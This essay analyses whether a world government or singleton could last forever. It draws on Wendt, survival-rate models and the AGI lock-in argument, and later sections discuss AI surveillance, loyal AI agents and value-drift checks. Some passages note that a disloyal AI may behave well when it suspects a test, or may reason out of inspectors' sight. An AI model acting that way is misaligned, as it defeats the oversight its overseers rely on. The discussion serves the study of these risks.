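*Global State Formation* argues that decolonisation has partly masked a continuing trend towards larger political units. It cites the succession of leading states, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and the growth of international organisations. A century of fragmentation is short compared with five thousand years, and Taagepera's data include earlier reversals. But a leading state does not necessarily have authority over the others, and most international organisations depend on their members' consent.

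Bostrom's list of ever higher levels has the same weakness. A chief could overrule villages, and a national government can overrule cities, but an alliance usually cannot overrule its members. Scholars who expect more global government disagree about whether it will have such authority. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), some envision a formal world state and others a much looser arrangement. Cooperation can even make mergers less attractive. Luxembourg can sell its goods throughout the European Union and rely on NATO for defence, so it has little reason to become part of France or Germany.

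### Wendt's five stages

Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that every arrangement of separate states is unstable, and that the world will keep changing until it has a state with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He cites Carneiro's count as supporting evidence, but his argument does not rely on a curve.

One force behind this change is the struggle for recognition. People and groups want others to accept that they have rights and a standing of their own, and they will sometimes die for it. A ruler may refuse to recognise them for centuries, but suppressing them takes resources, and they will resist when they can. The other force is war. States with no protector above them have to arm, and each has a reason to seek better weapons than its rivals, so war becomes more destructive. Thomas Hobbes thought that people needed a government because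 they were so easy to kill, and missiles and nuclear weapons have made states almost as vulnerable.

Wendt does not think dangerous weapons alone would lead to a world state. Nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. States that distrust one another may also fail to create an enforcer even if all would benefit from one. Recognition helps because states that accept one another's rights gradually start to see themselves as members of a group. Wendt divides the process into five stages but thinks the world may skip some or temporarily fall back to an earlier one.

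1. **A system of states.** No state recognises any other, and each may destroy its rivals. An empire that conquers them without recognising them will eventually face revolt. Evenly matched states wear each other out until they accept each other's right to exist, as European states did in 1648.
2. **A society of states.** States may still fight over a province, but they may not abolish one another. As weapons improve, even limited wars become very costly. People also have less reason to die in a war that does not threaten their country's existence, so they press their leaders to stop fighting.
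3. **A world society.** States settle disputes peacefully, and the lives of foreigners begin to count. But no state has to help another if an aggressive government comes to power somewhere. Suppose A and B are at peace and C threatens B. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile neighbour, so A has a reason to defend B.
4. **Collective security.** Every state defends every other. But each is still sovereign, so it can leave, rearm and stop recognising the rest. Individuals and small states want guarantees that somebody can enforce. Great powers resist, until the spread of destructive weapons makes them vulnerable too or smaller states unite into new great powers.
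5. **A world state.** A common authority makes the guarantees binding and can prevent members from leaving.

Wendt guesses that a world state will take 100 to 200 years to emerge, but his argument does not depend on the date. Such a state might not be a singleton, because it could control organised violence and leave economic policy entirely to its members, while a singleton must also be able to control taxation.

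### Is the last stage inevitable?

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that human free will has power over almost everything except death. Constructivism, the school of thought associated with Wendt, holds that people's ideas and choices shape world politics. Shannon therefore considers a world state possible but not inevitable.

Wendt published a reply alongside Shannon's critique, and his 2003 article had already addressed the problem of choice. He argues there that the destination is fixed, but that people can choose the route and the speed and are responsible for what happens on the way. He compares this to an embryo, which will develop into an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. But biologists know how embryos develop because they have observed many of them, and no one has observed a world like ours becoming a world state.

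In a probability model, a world state can be likely in the long run even if people have free will. Suppose that people's choices give a world state a 5 per cent chance of forming in each century. The chance that one will have formed is just over half after 14 centuries and about 95 per cent after 60. But this assumes that the chance does not shrink over time and that nothing else ends the process. Wendt makes an exception for outside shocks such as an asteroid, but the destructive wars in his own theory are a more serious problem. If each century also brought a 5 per cent chance of a war that ended civilization, the world state would come first only half the time.

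The world state would also have to last. If the chance of one forming were 5 per cent per century and the chance of it collapsing were 10 per cent, the world would have one only a third of the time in the long run. Wendt argues that a despotic world state would be unstable because it would deny people equal recognition. He also considers whether a world state might collapse because it had no outsiders, since states usually define themselves partly against them. He answers that it could define itself against its own violent past, as modern Germany does against the Nazi state.

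Wendt's answer to nationalism is less convincing. He argues that nations need recognition before they will willingly join something larger, so the creation of new states can be a step towards a world state. This may be true of some nations, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any change in the number of states will fit if mergers count as progress and break-ups count as preparation.

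### Technologies for and against central control

States grew larger in the past partly because of better ways to send orders and supervise officials. Bostrom expects surveillance, mind control, better communications and AI to help a singleton form. He expects cryptography, which keeps messages and transactions secret, to hinder centralised singletons.

AI could remove one of the main limits on surveillance, the labour it takes. If eight billion people each talked for two hours a day, a government would need two billion people working eight-hour shifts to listen to it all. AI systems could listen instead and alert an official only when they detected something suspicious.

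Encryption would stop a government from reading messages it intercepted. But if the government controlled the phones, it could read the messages before the phones encrypted them. Encryption also does little to hide troops, weapons factories or a large supply of electricity. It is more useful for hiding dangerous information, such as the design of a pathogen or a copy of a powerful AI system, which rebels could store on a small device.

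A central authority can use cryptography too. It can protect its orders from forgery, or require seven of ten officials to enter secret keys before a robot army will move. Requiring several keys would make it harder for one official to seize power, but the ten together could still be the top-level agency. Cryptography might therefore make a dictatorship less likely, and a singleton with divided control more likely, without reducing the overall chance of a singleton.

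AI does not always favour central government either, since rebels could use it to plan attacks or find weaknesses in the government's software. Much depends on who makes the chips. If one authority controlled every chip factory, it could build surveillance into the chips and deny rebels the computing power to run advanced AI. If many groups could make and inspect their own chips, encryption would protect them much better, and the authority would have to find their factories before it could stop them.

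## What separates a permanent singleton from a merely dominant power?

Bostrom's definition describes what an agency can do now, and the agency could later lose that ability. A world government might be able to defeat any rebellion this year, yet have an eighty-year-old founder and no agreed heir. Another might have inspectors who can find every existing kind of weapon but could not find one invented thirty years from now. Both governments would be singletons today, but either might be gone within a generation.

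One could read the definition more strictly, taking "any" threat to mean every threat that will ever arise. Every singleton would then be permanent by definition, but nobody could tell whether a regime was a singleton until the end of time. Bostrom seems to intend the weaker reading, since he writes only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable".

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also distinguish dominance from permanence. They imagine an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, "at least temporarily". To argue that it could stay dominant, they add two assumptions. The first is that it can produce any number of agents whose loyalty never changes, and the second is that it will try to keep its power for as long as possible. The second matters because a singleton could end if its ruler grew tired of governing, not only if there were a revolt.

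### What permanence requires

A dominant power would have to meet six conditions to be a permanent singleton.

1. It has no rival, and none can arise. The United States had no nuclear rival in 1945 but could not stop one from arising.
2. Nobody inside it can overthrow it, and this includes its own soldiers, officials and machines.
3. Each new ruler or official takes over the authority of the last one intact and uses it for the same purposes.
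4. Nobody can escape beyond its reach and build up strength there.
5. It can survive natural disasters, including rare ones such as the impact of a large asteroid.
6. Its risk of ending keeps falling, and falls fast enough that the regime does not become certain to end eventually.

Rivals, rebels, bad successors, emigrants and disasters each add to a regime's total risk. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another for a few decades, but not in the long run. Suppose a regime has eliminated every other danger but hands over power every 50 years, with a 0.5 per cent chance each time that the handover fails. It has a 61 per cent chance of surviving 100 handovers (5,000 years), but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 handovers (50,000 years).

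### The hazard rate

The sixth condition can be stated exactly. The hazard rate, *h*(*t*), is the chance per unit of time that a regime ends, given that it has lasted until then. A standard formula, which appears for example in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), gives the chance *S*(*T*) that the regime lasts until time *T*:

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*)

The integral adds up the hazard rate over the whole period to give the accumulated hazard. An accumulated hazard of 1 leaves a 37 per cent chance of survival, and one of 10 leaves about 1 chance in 22,000. If the total grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. If it never rises above 0.5, the regime has at least a 61 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Statisticians sometimes call the share of cases that never end the "cure fraction", according to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021).

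A low but constant risk of ending is therefore not enough to make a regime permanent. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending in each century would last 10,000 years on average, far longer than any state has, but its chance of lasting 100,000 years would be only about 1 in 23,000.

Even a falling hazard may not be enough, because it can fall too slowly. In the table below, the risk in both rows approaches zero. In the thousandth century it is about 1 in 1,000 in the first row and about 1 in a million in the second.

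| Risk of ending in century *n* | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | Chance of lasting 1,000 centuries | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(*n* + 1) | 9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(*n* + 1)² | 55% | 50% | 50% |

The risk of a regime losing power does not have to fall every year. A regime could go through a dangerous century and still be permanent, as long as the accumulated hazard over all time stayed finite.

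*Survival Strategies* (2008) works through a similar case for computer data. If the chance of surviving the first year is *p*, the chance of surviving each later year is *p* raised to a power that is multiplied each year by *b*, a fixed number below 1. The chance of surviving for ever is then the same as the chance of surviving 1/(1 − *b*) years at the original risk. If *b* is 0.6, that is two and a half years, so when *p* is 90 per cent, the chance of surviving for ever is about 77 per cent.

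Such a fall in risk need not take enormous effort. Suppose an archive keeps one copy of its records in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, replacing any it loses. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, the archive has an 89 per cent chance of never losing them all. But this assumes that the copies fail independently, and a single order to burn them could destroy them all at once.

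Finnveden and colleagues expect even a stable dominant institution to end when usable resources run out, if more powerful aliens have not ended it first. But a regime with a constant annual risk of ending can still be likely to survive a given finite period if that risk is low enough. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk must be no more than about 1 in 9.5 million.

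A permanent singleton would have to be much better at surviving natural disasters than present-day humanity. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. If that risk never changed, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding both outcomes for a million years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding them for ten million.

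### How long past empires lasted

Samuel Arbesman examined the lifetimes of 41 empires in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), using Taagepera's data for 3000 BC to AD 600. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the list and gives the mean lifetime as 220 years. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. On this model, an empire has about a 1 in 220 chance of ending in any given year, whatever its age, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is exp(−1000/220), or about 1 per cent.

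The list dates each empire from its "adulthood" and gives the Byzantine Empire only 350 years from AD 395, although Constantinople did not fall to the Ottomans until 1453. It therefore seems to measure how long empires stayed large, which is closer to dominance than to survival.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean lifetime was 298 years, and the exponential pattern again fitted well. An exponential distribution with this mean implies that about 3.5 per cent of empires, or about six of the 168, would last 1,000 years. Ciliberti names five that did, including Elam and the Republic of Venice.

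A larger study reached a different result. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. The pattern appeared in both of the study's datasets, one of 324 states and the other of 291, according to *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), an article by co-author Luke Kemp reprinted in the Bangladesh Post. It remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end in succession disputes. Age still raises the risk much less for states than for people. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

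This early rise makes very long lives rarer. If the average lifetime is still 220 years, but the risk climbs steadily from zero for two centuries and then levels off, the chance of lasting 1,000 years drops from about 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

The studies disagree about young states, and I give more weight to Scheffer and colleagues because they found the same pattern in two large datasets. But none of the studies finds that the risk falls once a state has survived for two centuries, let alone that it falls towards zero. The steady risk among old states may even hide further ageing. Fragile states end early, so the risk among the sturdier survivors should fall unless something else is pushing it up. Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible causes of declining resilience, including environmental damage, growing complexity and inequality, none of which requires a foreign rival.

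All these figures depend on what counts as the end of a state. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that the recorded endings range from the collapse of a whole society to a coup, and could include Rome's change from republic to empire. Dates are uncertain too. Elam lasted 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's, and Kemp left it out because its statehood or dates were too doubtful.

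A similar choice arises for a singleton. If a general overthrew a world dictator and took over his apparatus, the world would still be a singleton, but under a different top-level agency. The Chinese empire shows how much longer an office can last than its holders. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that emperors' reigns between 221 BC and 1911 ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years. The office of emperor lasted, with interruptions, for more than two thousand years. The six conditions above concern whether the same agency stays in power, which is harder to achieve than always having some single agency in charge.

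### What removing rivals would change

Past empires had competitors, so their lifetimes are only indirect evidence of how long a singleton would last. Ciliberti suggests that an old empire is no safer than a young one because both compete with neighbours that keep adapting. A singleton has no such neighbours, so its risk of collapse might be lower.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* describes a simulation of farming societies in which growing states annexed about 70 per cent of the others. The remaining 30 per cent collapsed from within, as their populations grew and too many members of the elite competed for too few positions. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, but they all eventually collapsed in this way.

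To combine the two sources very roughly, suppose that only 30 per cent of the risk to Arbesman's empires was internal and that a singleton faced only that risk. Its average lifetime would be about 730 years. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 26 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the empires, but its chance of lasting 10,000 years would still be only about one in a million. The simulation's programmers built internal collapse into every state, so the result does not prove that a singleton would suffer it, but it does show that a regime can satisfy the first condition completely and still fail the second.

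### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how a regime might become permanent even if it could not secure its power for long at first. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, use the 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. A regime that kept extending its security fast enough would stay secure indefinitely, which MacAskill calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

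The leaders might at first want only to stay in office, and start making particular laws permanent later. Finnveden and colleagues describe the same gradual process and argue that it would be easier than achieving permanence at once, because a regime could spread the effort over time, improve the technology along the way, and put off deciding exactly which values to preserve. They add that advanced AI could speed up technological and political change so much that leaders might need far more stable institutions just to stay in power for their natural lifespans. Once they had built those institutions, they might be able to extend the regime's life many times over with little extra effort.

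MacAskill does not put a number on "very likely", so suppose the risk of losing power is 5 per cent in each period, however long the period is. After 20 periods, or about 10 million years, the regime has a 36 per cent chance of still being in power. The chance then keeps falling towards zero, because the accumulated hazard grows by the same amount in every period. If the risk halves from each period to the next, the accumulated hazard stays finite, and about 90 per cent of such regimes last for ever.

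| Risk in the first 10 years | Same risk in each period: chance of lasting 10 million years | Same risk in each period: chance of lasting 11 trillion years | Risk halves each period: chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 98% |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 90% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 65% |

The middle columns show that a regime can have a good chance of lasting an astronomically long time without being permanent in the strict sense. But even a constant risk per period is a demanding assumption, because each period is twice as long as the last and the annual risk must therefore halve each time. In the twentieth period, which lasts more than five million years, the annual risk can be only about 1 in 100 million.

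When the risk per period also halves, most of the danger comes early. A regime that began with a 5 per cent risk would face about half of its lifetime risk in the first decade. If it survived the first five periods (310 years in total), its chance of lasting for ever would be about 99.7 per cent. This supports MacAskill's claim that the point of no return could come long before anyone had the technology for indefinite rule. It also means that waiting for the regime to weaken with age would probably fail.

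The main objection to the argument for escape velocity is that rulers have always wanted to secure their power, and many regimes had centuries to do it. If each secure period reliably produced a longer one, states should have become less likely to collapse as they aged, but the historical data show no such decline. MacAskill replies that past rulers died, could not determine their successors' values, and faced constant disruption, and that new technology could remove these limits. The argument therefore depends on whether technology can do this.

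MacAskill also thinks the American founders may already have achieved escape velocity for some of their values, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into permanent institutions. Those values have survived for 250 years, but this is weak evidence for his suggestion, because under Arbesman's constant hazard nearly a third of empires would last that long by chance.

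A permanent regime could become likely even if nearly every attempt to create one failed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should eventually enter one. Suppose each dominant power lasts 220 years on average and has a 1 per cent chance of making itself permanent. After 69 such powers, or about 15,000 years, one has more likely than not succeeded. As with Wendt's world state, this assumes that the chance does not shrink and that nothing else ends the process first.

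### Judging a regime that nobody has observed

No singleton has existed on a world scale, so nobody can estimate its hazard rate from experience. The 5 per cent figure in the example and the assumption that it halves are both invented. The calculations show which patterns of risk would allow permanence, but they cannot show that any real regime would follow one.

Even people living under a singleton would struggle to tell whether it was permanent. A regime with a 0.3 per cent annual risk of collapse has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. After 1,000 years without a serious revolt, its subjects could therefore be fairly confident that the average annual risk had been no higher than that. They could not tell whether it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, or whether it was falling.

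If a singleton had already lasted a long time, that would still be a reason to expect it to last longer. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) shows that things with longer pasts can tend to have longer futures even when their risk of ending in a given period is constant or rising, as long as observers are uncertain how large that risk is. Suppose a new singleton is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 1 per cent risk of ending each century, or fragile, with a 50 per cent risk. An observer should at first estimate the risk for the next century at about 25 per cent. If the singleton survives ten centuries, it is almost certainly sturdy, and the observer's estimate falls to about 1 per cent.

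The regime's actual risk of ending has stayed at 1 per cent per century in that time, and at that constant rate it will almost certainly end within 100,000 years. An observer who mistook the falling estimate of the risk for a fall in the risk itself would wrongly conclude that the regime might be permanent. To avoid this mistake, the observer would need to know what ended earlier regimes and whether this one had removed those causes.

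## Could a singleton prevent every kind of change that ended past regimes?

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that made past states unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technology and ideas, and rebellion from within. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim the list is complete, and the four causes overlap. But they argue that each depends on conditions that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove. If so, the short lives of past states are weak evidence about how long a regime with AGI would last.

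They use the term "dominant institution" for a regime with unrivalled power, an unlimited supply of loyal AI agents and the determination to stay in charge. Not every singleton would be one. A world republic with human soldiers might be able to defeat every rebellion and tax every province, but it would lack a supply of reliably loyal agents, and most of the argument for permanence depends on that supply.

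### Foreign intervention

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec Empire lasted about a century before Spanish soldiers and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

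A world government would have no foreign enemies and no prosperous neighbours whose success could discredit it, but this solution assumes that somebody can unite the world. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that uniting it would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. They add that a world government has only recently become technically possible, so the lack of one so far is little evidence about whether one will form. However, states also acquired nuclear weapons in that period, which make it much easier to refuse to join.

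### Ageing and death

When an authoritarian leader dies, the successor may want to use the same powers differently. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, where the party stayed in power but its policies changed. In extracts from his work published by Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

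Caplan calls succession "the key to longevity" and thinks it poses a dilemma for totalitarian states. They have to let future leaders learn about the outside world to keep up with freer rivals, but what those leaders learn may destroy their belief in the system. A world government would escape the dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore sees two great dangers: any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and any political movement towards world government.

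Caplan's explanation leaves open why the successors so often lost their nerve if they could have kept power by being as ruthless as the founders. A reader raises this question in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a post on Caplan's blog. Foreign influence is one possible answer. But if people who grow up inside a brutal system tend to tire of it anyway, uniting the world would not prevent that.

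Ageing may matter less than these cases suggest. Using a statistical model of political leaders' time in office, Anders Sandberg estimates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer than the current average of roughly 12. He finds that the people around a dictator usually remove him before he grows too old to rule. Stalin and Mao were unusual in ruling until they died.

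The four-year figure also depends on how dangerous a dictator's colleagues are. To see why, suppose a dictator faces one constant yearly risk from ageing and another from everything else, with values that reproduce Sandberg's averages. Then suppose the risk from everything else falls to a tenth of its original value.

| | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing |
|---|---|---|
| **Present risk from other causes** | 12 years | 16 years |
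| **A tenth of that risk** | 37 years | 160 years |

Ending ageing now adds 123 years instead of four. These figures are rough because the risk from ageing is not constant, but we clearly cannot use the estimate to judge how much ageing would matter to a dictator who had already eliminated most other dangers. Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine may explain the rise, or dictators may have become better at holding on to power.

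Medicine might one day end human ageing, and AGI systems would not age. With copies in many places, AGI systems would also survive accidents and assassinations. But a ruler who never died could still change their mind, so immortality alone would not keep a regime's policies the same.

### New technology and ideas

Finnveden and colleagues use agriculture and the printing press to show how technology can change a society's values, either by giving an advantage to groups that hold certain values or by changing how people communicate. Agriculture led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. The printing press later helped spread Protestantism.

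Technology would stop having this effect once there was nothing important left to invent, but a dominant institution might be safe long before then. A small advantage can decide a contest between equal groups, but if one group already controls nearly all the armies and factories, an invention that suits a powerless group's values is very unlikely to let that group catch up. AI systems might also be able to adopt a useful practice without coming to value it for its own sake. For example, a system whose goal was to preserve equality could set up a temporary chain of command to fight a flood.

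A regime could also ban an invention. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was largely isolated, but its government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign military threat to make it reverse such a ban.

The remedy works only if the institution can adopt or suppress every important invention before anyone uses it against the regime. Military dominance would also be little protection if the regime's own agents converted to a new idea, as some princes converted to Protestantism, so the regime would still have to keep its agents' values stable.

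### Rebellion from within

In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had orders to fire on protesters joined them instead, and the Russian tsar abdicated within a week. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish revolts of this kind, which succeed because the regime's supporters join in or stand aside, from revolts that succeed even though its supporters fight back. The Haitian revolution was closer to the second kind, since former slaves defeated the army Napoleon sent to subdue them.

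AI soldiers and officials that shared the regime's goals would never change sides. They could also do all the essential work, so a general strike would not threaten the regime. To defeat an uprising by everyone else, the regime would need a large enough advantage in power and enough surveillance to notice danger early.

In the extreme case, the regime could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, or roughly six times the world's current output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. If that continued, the yearly cost would fall to between about $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion after ten years.

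Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to go this far. They think it might only need to stop people from acquiring weapons that could threaten it or leaving for parts of space it did not yet control. They are least sure about cybersecurity, because hackers might be able to do worldwide damage to a highly centralised system but not to a decentralised one.

All this assumes that somebody solves the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version, because human-level AI would be enough and its goals would only have to be close to what the founders wanted. The institution could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid anyone else to build faster but less reliable systems. If nobody solves even this version, Finnveden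 and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to eventually rule the world.

### How an institution could keep its goals

The first task is to store a goal without damaging it. If each bit in a computer's memory had a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, a petabyte of data, or a million gigabytes, would pick up about 120,000 errors a day. If the computer stored every bit five times and reset all five copies each day to the value most of them held, the chance of even one lasting error in a billion years would be about 1 in 10,000. With only three copies of each bit, there would be about two million lasting errors over the same period.

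This method works against small, independent errors, but a meteorite that hit the computer would destroy all five copies of a bit at once. The institution would keep complete copies of its data in many places and replace any that it lost. If it had five sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction on any day, and always replaced a lost site within a day, the chance of losing all five at once in a billion years would be about 0.04 per cent. With these copies in place, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase the goal.

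A perfectly preserved text can still be unclear. If the founders wrote that all major decisions must be democratic, their successors might have to decide whether a person who has made a thousand copies of herself should have a thousand votes. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing the goal in the mind of an AI system. Before the founders died, the system could discuss hundreds of such cases with them until it understood what they meant. The institution would save this system and start it up, unchanged, whenever a hard question arose.

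The saved system would have to learn about the new world before it could judge, and how it learned might affect its answer. The institution would therefore start several copies, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the case. The copies could also help decide what to tell further copies. If their verdicts depended on which argument they heard first, the institution would know that something had gone wrong. It could also give an uninformed copy a short, accurate summary of what a better-informed system wanted to do. If the uninformed copy was sure that the plan broke a rule it would never want anyone to break, the better-informed system had probably drifted from the original goal.

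Most AI systems would do more ordinary work, and the institution could regularly return them to a state that it had tested thoroughly. It could not reset an AI researcher every day if the work required years of experience, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each of the researcher's ideas. Any copy that became suspicious could have the researcher tested.

Majority votes among copies would catch random drift. Suppose that each of 11 copies has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, independently of the others, and that drifted copies always vote the wrong way. The majority would then be wrong only about once in 3,400 votes. But if 1 per cent of votes involved an argument that misled every copy, the majority would be wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, however many copies voted.

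When the copies could not agree, the institution could choose an imperfect option that was certainly not disastrous, and keep its systems away from whatever had caused the disagreement. A very cautious regime might ban philosophy, or stop all technological and social change, so that it never met a question its founders had not considered. It would lose whatever its people might have discovered, but its values could last even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be allowed to examine them.

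### How sure the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues consider it well established that an institution with AGI could preserve information about its goals, and that a dominant institution could prevent others from overthrowing it. They are less sure that AI systems would keep acting on those goals. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all internal drift if it wanted to.

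They are most confident that a civilization on Earth could be stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. Lasting for trillions of years would be harder. Complex life on Earth will probably die out within one or two billion years as the sun changes, so the civilization would have to develop the technology to leave. It might also face physical events that nobody has yet discovered. Leaving aside the possibility of aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and even on a cautious view they would put the probability at 20 per cent or more.

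These are judgments about what people could build if they had AGI and wanted stability. The probability that anyone will build such an institution could be much lower.

### Would a world government rot?

The economist Robin Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot* whether a world government would decay from within. Large computer programs decay because each change makes their parts depend on one another in new ways, until further changes become so expensive that people replace the whole program. Hanson thinks legal systems decay in a similar way, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. But industries with many competing firms, and the living world as a whole, keep producing new things even as their individual members die. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would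 belong to.

The methods for preserving goals do not fully answer this objection, because a government can keep its original goals and still become worse at achieving them. Finnveden and colleagues would have supervisors check that each AI system did its job reasonably well. However, the problems in Hanson's examples come from connections between parts, so testing each part separately could miss them.

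A singleton could greatly slow the decay of its software by stagnating, since programs decay largely because people add features or change the hardware. If it wanted to keep developing, it could instead write new systems from scratch, test them in simulations, and switch over when they worked. With no competitors to weed out its failing parts, a singleton would have to find and replace them itself, and each replacement could change its goals.

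Hanson has since described a case in which rot might not come soon enough. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers futarchy, a system Hanson invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Hanson thinks a world government of any existing type probably would not last long, but one run by futarchy might be much more competent. If its goal was to preserve itself as long as possible while keeping its residents content, it might prevent rivals from arising as humanity dwindled towards extinction.

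### Immortality without stable values

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objects that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but its values change too. Hanson doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate part of the mind that learning cannot affect.

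Finnveden and colleagues rely on more than immortality. A city's values can change because new people keep moving in and growing up there, and software changes mostly because programmers edit it. An unedited copy of an old program, running on a faithful simulation of the old computer, will still do what it always did. Finnveden's group also accepts that an AI's values may be mixed up with everything else it knows, as a person's seem to be, so they want to consult copies that have learned as little as possible. Hanson is right that an AI official could change over a thousand years of continuous service, but a newly started copy would have had very little time to change.

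### Flaws that are there from the start

Resetting a system to its original state also restores its original mistakes. Suppose the founders tell their AI never to act without the people's consent, but the AI has an undetected weakness in how it reasons about consent. Four hundred years later, an official argues that a vote is unnecessary when its result is predictable. The argument is wrong, but because of this weakness, every copy of the AI votes to accept it, including fresh copies. No alarm goes off, because no copy has changed.

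The institution could reduce this danger by consulting minds of different designs, which might not share the weakness, or by refusing to act on any new argument about its basic principles. But it would first have to recognise such arguments, and the AI it used to do this might have the same weakness. New technology also keeps raising questions of principle, so a regime could not easily ban philosophy while continuing to develop technology.

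I find this more worrying than random drift, because adding copies does nothing to reduce it. But it threatens the founders' intentions more than the regime's survival. A singleton that stopped holding votes could remain in power for millions of years while every official believed that it still governed by consent.

### Competitors from elsewhere

Hanson also points out that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would meet expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so it could not count on lasting forever. Finnveden and colleagues largely agree, and treat aliens as the main exception to their argument because aliens might already be stronger than the institution when the two first met. In a model they cite, the first sighting of another civilization is billions of years away, even on assumptions that make aliens fairly common.

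What happened next would depend on whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. If nobody could conquer territory that others already held, the institution could keep its part of space for as long as its resources lasted. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled everything still within reach by then would never meet another outsider. None of this affects the claim about millions of years.

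### Can anyone see what an AI system wants?

Many of these safeguards require the institution to inspect the internal workings of its AI systems because, as with the AGI that enforced a treaty, behavioural tests would not be enough. Inspectors might notice that a disloyal system was behaving well because it suspected a test. They might also detect a change in an AI researcher's goals without having to read the argument that caused it, which could affect the inspectors too.

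Finnveden and colleagues were hopeful partly because a team at OpenAI had explained a small part of one neural network in great detail. People could never do this for every part of a large network, but many copies of an AGI might. So far, the leading laboratories have struggled to produce complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to more immediate safety problems.

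Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Inspectors who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more, so it is more urgent to examine the model's internal activity.

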